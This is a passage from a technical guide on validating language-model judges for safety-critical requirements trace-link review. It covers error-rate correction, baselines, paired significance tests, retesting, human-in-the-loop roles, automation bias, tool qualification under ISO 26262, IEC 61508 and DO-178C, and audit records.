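With TVR's error rates, if the model flags 1.44% of the links in a batch, probably about 1% of all links in that batch are defective. But the false-alarm rate is uncertain, and varying it across its 95% interval gives estimates from 0.5% to 1.2%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the flags and the error rates.

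They also show how to divide a labelling budget between the two classes. A team first labels a small pilot set, such as ten cases of each class, and then labels more of whichever class adds more uncertainty to the estimate. When defects are rare, that is usually the class of sound links, because the false-alarm rate affects the estimate most. A team that wants to know the miss rate needs a different plan, because it has to label defective links instead.

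The correction doesn't identify the missed defects. It also assumes that the error rates are the same in the new batch as in the labelled cases, and the result can be badly wrong if they aren't. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to mark two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw marks put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of error rates widened the gap to 21.8 points, with a confidence interval that ruled out a lead for Gemma 3 12B.

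The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's, so one set of error rates could not describe both. In engineering review, the same problem could arise if a team measured the error rates on one supplier's requirements and applied them to another's. The team should first label a sample from each supplier and check that the error rates are similar.

Fiedler recommends that reports give the error rates for each class with their intervals, state whether the results are corrected, and explain where the labelled cases came from. A reader can then work out what the results would mean at another defect rate.

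### What to compare the system with

A miss rate of 7% could be excellent or poor, depending on what simpler methods achieve on the same cases. A team needs at least these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures | In the TVR study? |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | How far a high score reflects the mix of cases | No, but easy to work out |
| Instruction only | The value of having examples | Yes |
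| Fixed examples | The value of a database | Yes |
| Random examples | The value of choosing similar cases | No |
| Label of the nearest case | The value of the language model | No |
| Small trained classifier | Whether another use of the labels works better | No |

The random examples should match the retrieved ones in number and mix of labels, so that the only difference is how the program chose them. TVR's comparison of six retrieved examples with 16 fixed ones changed both the number of examples and how they were chosen. The team should also draw several random sets.

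Copying the label of the nearest example, or taking a vote among several nearby ones, is often almost as accurate as using the model. *TaskVICL* (2026) used labelled images as examples for a model that answers questions about pictures. On one dataset, a vote of the four nearest images was right 93.2% of the time about objects and 62.6% about their surroundings, while the model was right 94.5% and 63.7% of the time. In the comparison on table rows by Wang and colleagues, the vote was more accurate on average than the model at every database size they tried.

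The model's answer differs from the vote mainly when the retrieved examples have different labels. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini ten similar examples for sorting news articles by topic. For about half of the articles, all ten examples had the same label, and the model's answer matched the vote 99.4% of the time. For the rest, it matched 82% of the time. A team should therefore look separately at cases with mixed labels, since cases where all the labels match show little about what the model adds.

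Copying labels can also reveal a flaw in the test. If copying does very well when the team splits the data by link but much worse when the team splits it by system requirement, the first test probably contained many near-copies of the labelled examples.

A trained classifier may be the hardest of these methods to beat. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) compared trained classifiers with prompted language models at judging whether documents were relevant to a search query. They trained a separate small model for each query on 64 to 256 human-judged documents. These models' agreement with human judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for five much larger language models, including GPT-4o. Giving the language models eight labelled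 examples did not consistently help.

The eight examples were a random sample of each label rather than the most similar documents, so retrieval might have done better. The small model also had an advantage, because its makers had already trained it to rank documents from the same collection. Still, only about eight of the 64 documents in the smallest training set were relevant, so a team shouldn't assume that it has too few defects to train a classifier. A fair comparison would train the classifier on the same database that supplies the examples and test both methods on the same cases.

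It also helps to know how well a person does on the same task. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models score answers that three people had already scored. The scores of 36 models correlated strongly with the human average, but only 27 of these agreed with individual people at least about as well as the people agreed with one another. A model's scores can correlate strongly with people's even if it is consistently too harsh or too lenient. In a requirements review, an engineer could judge the test links without seeing the labels. A system that misses 7% of the defects looks much better if the engineer misses 5% than if the engineer misses none.

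### Comparing two systems on the same cases

When two systems judge the same cases, the cases that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If $b$ is the number of cases that only the first system gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With fewer than 25 such cases, a team should use an exact version, which calculates how likely a split that uneven would be if each case were a coin toss. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, switches between the two versions automatically and calculates Wilson intervals.

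Niu and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is meant for two separate samples. According to *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of maths tutoring that scored the same 2,250 dialogues by two criteria, such a test is inappropriate when the cases are the same. In TVR, retrieval missed 14 defects and the fixed examples missed 25, but the totals don't reveal how many defects both missed. This makes a large difference to the result:

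| Missed only with retrieved examples | Missed only with fixed examples | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.03 |
| 14 | 25 | 0.11 |

All three rows fit the published totals. If retrieval missed no defect that the fixed examples caught, it is clearly better at finding defects. But if the two prompts missed entirely different defects, the difference could be chance. The first row is probably closer to the truth, because the same model tends to make similar errors when given similar prompts. Niu and colleagues could check which row is right from their saved verdicts. A team should publish these counts, or at least keep every verdict.

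Paired testing also needs fewer cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 comparisons between models and found that the paired test typically needed about half as many questions as the unpaired formula. The reduction ranged from a quarter to four-fifths and was largest for models whose results were most alike.

The team should run McNemar's test separately on defective and sound links. Because sound links are far more common, a test on all links together mostly compares false alarms. McNemar's test also assumes that cases are independent, so its p-values are too small when many links share a system requirement. The bootstrap avoids this problem if it resamples whole system requirements and keeps both systems' verdicts on each link together.

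### Results by type of defect and by distance

An overall miss rate can hide a kind of defect that the system nearly always misses. A team should count misses separately for each kind, such as a missing message, a link to the wrong type of fault, or a requirement that clears a fault code it should set. Niu and colleagues describe the usual cause of TVR's misses but don't give a miss rate for each kind.

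Dividing the defects into groups leaves few in each. With 204 defects in five equal groups, a group with no misses could still have a true miss rate of 7%. For a rare kind with seven examples and no misses, the true rate could be 35%. The team should print the counts next to the percentages. It may also have to collect or construct extra defects of the most dangerous kinds, beyond their natural share.

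The distance to the nearest labelled cases matters as well. A team can compare the miss rates of close and distant links, using the same similarities that it recorded to set a minimum. It can then estimate the miss rate in a project with a different mix (all figures invented):

| Distance to nearest rejected case | Miss rate | Share of defects in the test | Share of defects in a new project |
|---|---|---|---|
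| Close | 2% | 60% | 20% |
| Middle | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Far | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall miss rate | | 4.7% | 11.9% |

The system is the same in both columns, but its miss rate more than doubles because the new project has more defects unlike anything in the database. The team can't know in advance where the new project's defects are, but it can measure the distances of all the new links as a rough guide.

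### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, embedding, prompt, database and rule. If any of them changes, the old error rates may no longer hold:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Different errors with the same examples | Retune, then rerun the test cases |
| Embedding model | Different examples, and similarity limits that no longer fit | Re-embed the database, retune and rerun |
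| Prompt | A stricter or more lenient reading of the rule | Rerun |
| Database | New examples in some prompts | Rerun after each large batch or new kind of case |
| Governing rule | Outdated labels in both the database and the test set | Relabel both, then rerun |

A new model rarely requires new labels, because it can judge the test cases people have already labelled, but it may need a different prompt. The best instruction that Alturayeif and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini mentions that the requirements come from an aerospace system. Their best one for GPT-4o leaves this out and tells the model to reason about the link first. Niu and colleagues also advise choosing k and the similarity measure again for new data.

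With a hosted model, an unusually high flip rate on saved prompts also calls for a full retest.

A team can retest whenever the database has grown by a set amount, such as a tenth, and whenever engineers add the first cases with a new wording or a new kind of defect. Retesting after every new case would be impractical, since the database may grow daily. The test cases must stay out of the database throughout, even if they would make useful examples.

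Before switching to a new version, the team wants to know that its miss rate is no worse. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove this, because a small test can overlook a large difference. The team should choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and check that the confidence interval for the increase in the miss rate stays below it. *MisconceptDialogue* shows how many cases this can take. With 530 dialogues in each group, it could establish that two success rates differed by less than five points when the observed gap was 0.6 points, but not when it was 2.1 points. That comparison treated the groups as separate samples. A paired design, which tests both versions on the same cases, would need fewer cases, but few review teams have close to 530 defects.

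A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries ten prompts on it over a year and keeps the best, it has tuned on the test cases, and the best prompt's score will be too high. The team can slow this down by experimenting on the tuning set and running only the final candidate on the test set. It should also regularly add newly labelled links, including a random sample of those the model passed, and report the results on these separately.

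## Where the verdict belongs in the review process

When the model misses a defect by answering "yes", the consequence depends on how engineers use the verdict. They can use it as an extra check after reviewing every link themselves, to decide which links to review first, or to filter out the "yes" links, which they then never open.

Suppose a team used the verdicts from TVR's main test in each role. The model flagged 200 of the 2,132 links, missed 14 defects and raised ten false alarms:

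| Role | Links an engineer reviews | Result of a miss | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check | All 2,132, then the disagreements | The engineer's own verdict stands | A second look at a sound link |
| Queue order | All 2,132, flagged links first | The engineer reaches the defect late | The engineer reaches a sound link early |
| Filter | The 200 flagged links | Nobody reviews the defect | One unnecessary review |

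Using the model as an extra check is the safest role, because it can only add to what people find, but it saves no time. If an engineer working alone misses 5% of the defects, or about ten links, and the model's misses are unrelated to the engineer's, the model will flag nine or ten of those links. Adding its ten false alarms gives the engineer about 20 links to reopen. The engineer should not reopen links that they rejected and the model passed, because they might then withdraw a correct rejection.

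Ordering the queue helps when defects need to be found early, for instance because a supplier needs weeks to correct a requirement. But the 200 flagged links are followed by 1,932 others, of which only one in 138 is defective, and few people stay attentive for that long. If the team runs out of time and accepts the remaining links unread, it is using the queue as a filter without having decided to.

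A deliberate filter saves more than 90% of the reading, but it is the only role in which a miss by the model leads directly to an unreviewed defect.

### Evidence from static analysis

The best evidence on filters comes from software bug detection. A static analyser examines code without running it and warns of possible errors. Many of the warnings are false alarms, so teams have begun to use language models to filter those out. A miss occurs when the model removes a warning about a real bug.

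Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, compared two ways of doing this on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs. In the first, a model reads the code and decides. They tested BugLens, an earlier system of this kind, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second, their own system EVIDENT, the model only prepares the input for a precise analyser called Eva, and Eva's result decides. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

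| Method | What decides | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | Model | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | Model | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | Model | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| EVIDENT | Analyser | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy, but it is the only tool that removed no real bugs. With three other models, it removed 78 to 98 false alarms and no real bugs, while BugLens removed 4 to 17 real bugs. Across all four models, EVIDENT removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms. Codex did better when told to be careful, but it still removed more than a quarter of the real bugs.

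One of the bugs shows how a model's reasoning can be convincing but wrong. A driver rejects any value above 16, then uses the value to limit a loop that writes to a list with 16 places. A user can get past this seemingly sufficient check by supplying a negative 64-bit number, which the driver later stores in 32 bits. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check, becomes 17 when the driver shortens it, and makes the loop write past the end of the list. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

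Eva can follow every possible value through such code, but it can't analyse a whole driver. In EVIDENT, the model therefore writes a harness, a small program that sets up only the code around the warning. The model could build its own assumption into the harness, for example by limiting the value to between 0 and 16, and Eva would then never analyse the negative number. EVIDENT requires the harness to give such inputs their full range. It then checks that no later step narrows the range, that Eva reaches the suspicious operation, and that the harness does not skip part of the reported path. If a harness fails these checks and the model can't repair it, the warning stays in the engineers' list.

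Li and colleagues also loosened these restrictions one at a time. When the model chose the input values itself and nothing checked the harness, the system filtered out nine real bugs. With full-range inputs but no checks, it filtered out one. In another test, every other restriction stayed in place, but GPT-5.5 made the final decision and could read Eva's results. That version filtered out four real bugs and slightly fewer false alarms than Eva alone. In three of those four cases, the model made mistakes about how C handles integers.

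Missing none of the 40 bugs is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. The bugs were also not very varied, since 39 came from one detector and two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues also developed the three checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. The comparison with the other methods is much stronger evidence than the absence of misses.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, a study of bug warnings at Tencent, appears to favour letting the model decide, but its best method dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs, or roughly 13 to 26 of 105. In that method, a model judges whether the reported path through the code can occur, using conditions that a static analyser extracted. The method removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. Its accuracy was 93% to 94% with each of four models, but a program that dismissed every warning would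 have been 76% accurate.

At Tencent, adding example cases to a basic prompt made three of the four models more accurate, but all four caught fewer real bugs. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.72 while the share of bugs it caught fell from 0.83 to 0.74, a drop that would make the examples a poor choice for a filter despite the higher accuracy.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* suggests that the best method, with the model DeepSeek-R1, could replace at least one round of manual review "without compromising reliability". At Tencent, developers review every warning, and a second person then rechecks those they dismissed. Each look takes about ten minutes. From the published rates, one can estimate what different arrangements would mean for the 433 warnings in the study:

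| Arrangement | Human time | Real bugs that no person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Two human rounds | About 127 hours | 0 |
| Model first, then one person checks every warning | About 72 hours | 0 |
| Model as a filter | About 18 hours | About 15 |

The suggestion is reasonable if a person still looks at every warning the model dismisses. It would be wrong to conclude that the model could replace both rounds.

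When a model decides, a team knows the model's measured miss rate but has no assurance about any single case. In EVIDENT, by contrast, Eva's result covers every possible run of the harness, so the remaining doubt is whether the harness left something out. The three checks reduce that doubt but don't remove it.

The work could be divided similarly for the lost-message question, because the system requirement is almost program code. The model would identify the message whose loss the stakeholder requirement describes, and an ordinary program would search the list for that name. The search can't skip message 1 or return message 9 in its place. The model could still pick "RUN" from the trigger condition, so a second rule would send the link to an engineer whenever the chosen name appears in that condition. Nobody has published a test of this design for requirements.

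### Whether people catch a wrong verdict

Two of the three roles rely on an engineer who reviews every link, and that engineer may be less careful after seeing a "yes". *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises experiments on this effect, which psychologists call automation bias. A review of studies on clinical decision support found that wrong advice led people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Explanations can make people rely on advice more, except when checking it is much easier than doing the task alone. People rely on advice less if they must decide before seeing it.

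Most lost-message verdicts are easy to check, because an engineer can search the system requirement for the message's name. A verdict is hard to check when the model has picked the trigger message. "RUN appears in both requirements" is true, and an engineer in a hurry might accept it as a reason.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, develops a mathematical theory of how a model's output can narrow an engineer's thinking. It compares four ways of working together. In the riskiest, the engineer reads the model's analysis first. In another, both work separately and someone combines the results. If the engineer notices a given defect with probability $q_h$ and the model with probability $q_m$, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is

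$$(1-q_h)(1-q_m)$$

If the engineer catches 95% of defects, the model catches 93%, and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.07, or 0.35%, when they work separately. Now suppose the engineer sees the verdict first and, because of the "yes", catches only 70% (an invented figure) of the defects that the model missed. If the engineer confirms every defect that the model flags, the pair misses 0.07 × 0.30, or 2.1%. That is six times as many as when they work separately, but still fewer than the 5% that the engineer misses alone. The pair would do worse than the engineer alone if the engineer caught fewer than about 29% of the model's misses. This could happen, since the defects that the model misses may also be hard for people to find, and a manager who sees the model finish in minutes may give the engineer less time.

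Siddique estimates, without having measured it, that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking what the model found and the rest looking for what it left out. The theory also concerns hazard analysis, where the main danger is a hazard that nobody thinks of. In a link review, the question already identifies the item to check, so there is less that an engineer could overlook because of the model's answer. The most relevant field evidence that Siddique cites is an experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

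No published experiment shows whether engineers do better when they also see the retrieved cases. A rejected case that differs only in a message name could draw their attention to the name. But three accepted cases with similar wording could look like support for a "yes", even though they contain no evidence about the new link.

A team can test this itself by giving some engineers the links alone, others the links with verdicts, and a third group the links with verdicts and retrieved cases. It would then count how many wrong "yes" verdicts each group overturned, and how many correct ones. The 51 defects that TVR passed in the test with unfamiliar wording would be good material because they are real model errors rather than invented ones.

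The only practitioner feedback on TVR comes from the two engineers at the project meeting, who saw the accuracy figures and some selected explanations but did not use the system. They expected it to save time and thought the explanations would help them check verdicts quickly and trust them more. They also asked for a version that can handle larger datasets and for fewer false positives. Niu and colleagues use "false positives" to mean misses, so the engineers may have wanted fewer misses, though they could have meant false alarms. These are opinions, and an engineer who trusts a verdict more won't necessarily notice when it is wrong.

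Using a second model as reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. Liu and Gao gave models functions from C and C++ programs with notes from an analyser, some of them false. When a note wrongly claimed that a missing safety check was present, the models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. Notes that wrongly claimed a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. A second model that sees the first one's verdict may therefore be least critical of a wrong "yes", which is the dangerous error.

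Telling a model to distrust the notes did not reliably help. When the notes were falsely reassuring, checking each one in a separate request and then showing the model which had failed raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. The simplest precaution is to have the second model judge the link without seeing the first verdict.

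### Sending uncertain cases to experts

Instead of reviewing every link, experts could review only those where the model is unsure. Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems*, simulated this with GPT-4o and 1,096 Python functions, about a tenth of them vulnerable. Their measure of confidence is the gap between the logarithms of the probabilities of the two most likely answers. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is

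$$C=\left|\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}\right|$$

A 60–40 split gives 0.41 and a 99–1 split gives 4.6. The functions with the lowest scores went to an expert:

| Prompt | F1 with no expert | Expert sees a random half | Expert sees the least certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ten examples of various weaknesses | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Two examples of the weakness in question | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

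Without examples, the model's confidence was no better than chance at finding its errors. With examples it became useful, even though the examples hardly improved the verdicts themselves. This is an additional reason to put labelled cases in the prompt. The examples were fixed, so whether retrieved ones would help more is unknown. (The last row also covers only 606 of the functions.)

The simulation assumes that the expert is always right, so its results are upper limits. The model was too inaccurate to work alone. Its confidence scores were commonly between 10 and 20, and a score of 10 means the model assigned one answer about 22,000 times the probability of the other. These confidence scores were useful for ranking functions but meaningless as probabilities.

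The greatest weakness of this approach is that the model can miss a problem and still be confident. Farr and colleagues propose using the model as a filter, so that code it confidently calls safe is cleared for use with no human review. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, models repeated even their high-risk errors consistently, so routing by confidence would leave many such errors in the cleared group.

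A team can add signals that do not depend on the model's confidence. It can refer a link to an engineer when a similarity method disagrees with the verdict, when the verdict changes between runs, or when the database has no close match. It should also refer a link when the program gets no usable answer. EVIDENT does this with warnings it cannot resolve. The three weaker models produced six unresolved results on real bugs, and all six warnings stayed in the engineers' list.

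Experts should also see a random sample of the links that the system passes, which can reveal that it is missing defects but won't catch most of them. An engineer who checked 200 of TVR's 1,932 passed links would have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 14 missed defects, but would find only one or two on average.

### What safety standards require of the tool

Safety standards classify a tool mainly by what its errors could cause. For cars, the rules are in clause 11 of ISO 26262-8, whose 2018 edition is still current. Comments on a working draft of the revision closed in March 2026, according to the Albanian standards office DPS, and the consultancy Omnex (2026) expects the new edition in the second quarter of 2028.

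Under clause 11, a team first decides the tool impact. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, the impact is TI2 if an error in the tool could put a safety-relevant fault into the product or prevent someone from detecting an existing one, and TI1 otherwise. The team then rates its confidence that someone would prevent or detect the tool's error as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (all other cases). The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always at TCL1, while a TI2 tool's level has the same number as its detection rating. According to Siemens' summary of the clause, TCL2 and TCL3 require further qualification, but TCL1 does not.

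Suppose the lost message matters to a safety function, such as automatic braking. One plausible classification is:

| Role | Could a wrong "yes" hide the defect? | Would someone detect the error? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check | No, the full review is already complete (TI1) | Not needed | TCL1 |
| Queue order | Yes, if reviewers rush the last links (TI2) | Yes, if they review every link properly (TD1) | TCL1 |
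| Filter | Yes (TI2) | Perhaps, in later tests (TD2 or TD3) | TCL2 or TCL3 |

The filter's level depends on the later tests. A test written from the stakeholder requirement would block message 1 and check that the fault code appears, but one written from the faulty system requirement would not. If the project tests every message from the stakeholder requirement in this way, it could argue for TD1, and the filter would then need no qualification.

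Otherwise the team has to qualify the tool. ISO 26262 allows four kinds of evidence: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development of the tool under a safety standard. A team that rents a model from a cloud provider can hardly evaluate how the model was developed or show that its development followed a safety standard. In practice the team would have to rely on validation, which here means testing the system on enough labelled defects to support a claim about its miss rate.

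IEC 61508, the general standard that many industry standards build on, defines three classes of offline tools. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the running software. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so its errors can leave a defect undiscovered but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce a defect into the software. A model that checks trace links fits T2, so the team has to document what the tool does and assess how much the team relies on it and how it could fail. Edition 2, from 2010, is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for edition 3, and voting on Part 2 of that edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

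In aviation software, DO-178C determines whether a tool must be qualified, and DO-330 describes how. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a team must qualify a tool when it relies on the tool's output without fully verifying that output by hand. A filter that replaces only the manual link review would need the lowest qualification level, TQL-5. If a "yes" also justified dropping another check, such as a later design review, the stricter criterion 2 would apply. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) lists that criterion's levels as TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software and TQL-5 for the rest.

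For a system with retrieval, the harder part of DO-330 is handling change. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the tool's version, operating environment, requirements and supporting records all stay the same. Otherwise, the team has to analyse which parts of the qualification still hold. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool for proving properties of software, describes the same difficulty with that tool, which may need to be qualified again after every release that changes its abilities.

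Adding cases to the database every day would keep changing the tool, so the practical solution is to freeze the database. Engineers would keep adding cases to a working copy, and the team would release a new version every few months after a retest. The model must also stay fixed, which rules out a hosted model that the provider can change without notice.

None of these rules was written with language models in mind, and guidance on AI tools is still incomplete. BSI, the British standards body, says a new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will cover the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. Siddique cites an annex on qualifying AI tools in the first part of the series. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. The engineering consultancy LHP advises teams to treat the whole AI workflow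 as a tool and work out its confidence level under clause 11 before assuming it is TCL1. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of language models by how independently the model acts, what its errors could cause, and how easily people can inspect its output.

Siddique goes further and argues that teams should qualify the workflow instead of the tool, because the same tool can help or harm depending on how people use it. Clause 11 partly allows for this, since the same model gets different levels in the three roles. But the ratings for the extra check and the queue depend on the assumption that engineers review as carefully with the model as without it, and clause 11 doesn't require the team to test that.

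### A safety argument for model judges

A standard does not specify what evidence would justify trusting a model's judgement. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* that the safety case should rest on the points in a process where the output is evaluated. They propose that each evaluation combine several weighted measures, treat critical errors separately and call in a person when the evaluators disagree.

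Their example is the risk assessment before an operation. One model acts as the anaesthetist and summarises a patient's risks, and others act as specialists, such as a cardiologist. A judge model compares the summaries. It scores coverage of the specialist's risks ($c$), critical items ($s$), correctness ($r$), order of priority ($p$) and recommended actions ($a$), each from 0 to 1, and combines them:

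$$100\,(0.3c+0.3s+0.2r+0.1p+0.1a)$$

If the anaesthetist's summary leaves out one critical item, $s$ can be at most 0.4. With perfect marks for everything else, the total would still be 82, which counts as medium agreement. To keep good marks on minor points from hiding a dangerous error, a second rule limits the total to 69 after such an omission and sends the case to a person.

Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be high because the anaesthetist and the specialist agree, even when both have overlooked the same risk. For example, both might miss that a patient has had bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable to high oxygen levels for life. They also acknowledge that measures such as whether a statement is "factually supported" have no exact definition, so nobody can show how the judge arrived at a number. The judge's own explanation is not evidence of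 how it calculated the score. They want ordinary program code to do the calculations wherever possible. They report no error rates, so their proposal is a design for a safety argument and doesn't show that such an argument succeeds.

A yes-or-no verdict on a link avoids some of these problems. The judge doesn't write a long summary, so it can't leave something out of one, and Clegg and colleagues note that most of the adequate results for model judges in safety-critical settings come from classification tasks. The separate treatment of critical errors is also easy to apply to link verdicts. If a text search does not find message 1 in the system requirement, the link goes to an engineer, even if the model answers "yes" and every other measure supports that answer.

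Shared errors are a bigger concern when judges use retrieval. Two models that receive the same six examples can both follow the same wrong label, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. A second judge is more informative if it uses different examples, or if it is a method such as text search that uses none.

### What to record for each verdict

An auditor or engineer who questions a verdict a year later needs to know how it came about and what people did with it:

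| What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Both requirements and the question, as they stood | Seeing whether a later edit has made the verdict outdated |
| Versions and settings of the language and embedding models | Finding every verdict from a version with a known fault |
| The full prompt, with the retrieved cases, their labels and similarities | Finding verdicts that used a label someone later corrected |
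| The database version | Repeating the search |
| The raw output, and any rule that sent the link to a person | Telling a "no" from a failed run |
| The engineer's decision, reason, name and date | Showing who accepted the link and why |
| Whether the engineer saw the verdict before deciding | Measuring how often people defer to it |

An engineer may discover that one of TVR's rejected cases should have been accepted. Each prompt includes three of the 204 rejected cases, so each case appears in about 31 of the 2,132 prompts on average. If the team has kept the prompts, it can recheck only the verdicts that used the mislabelled case instead of all 2,132.

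The team should also keep a description of the whole system. Slides on automotive tools from LLVM (2025) list the contents of such a description, including the intended use, the configuration, the expected behaviour when something goes wrong, and known problems with their workarounds. For TVR, the first known problem would be the confusion between trigger messages and lost messages. One workaround would be to refer links where the trigger message also appears in the system requirement.

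EVIDENT is a good example of how to record a single verdict. It stores the harness, the result of each check and the analyser's output, so another engineer can rerun the analysis without relying on anything the language model wrote. A trace-link system could similarly store the message name that the model identified and the line of the system requirement where a program found it.

The engineers' decisions also show whether the human check is working. Ten of the 200 links that TVR flagged were false alarms, so an engineer who confirmed all 200 as defective probably wasn't reading them.
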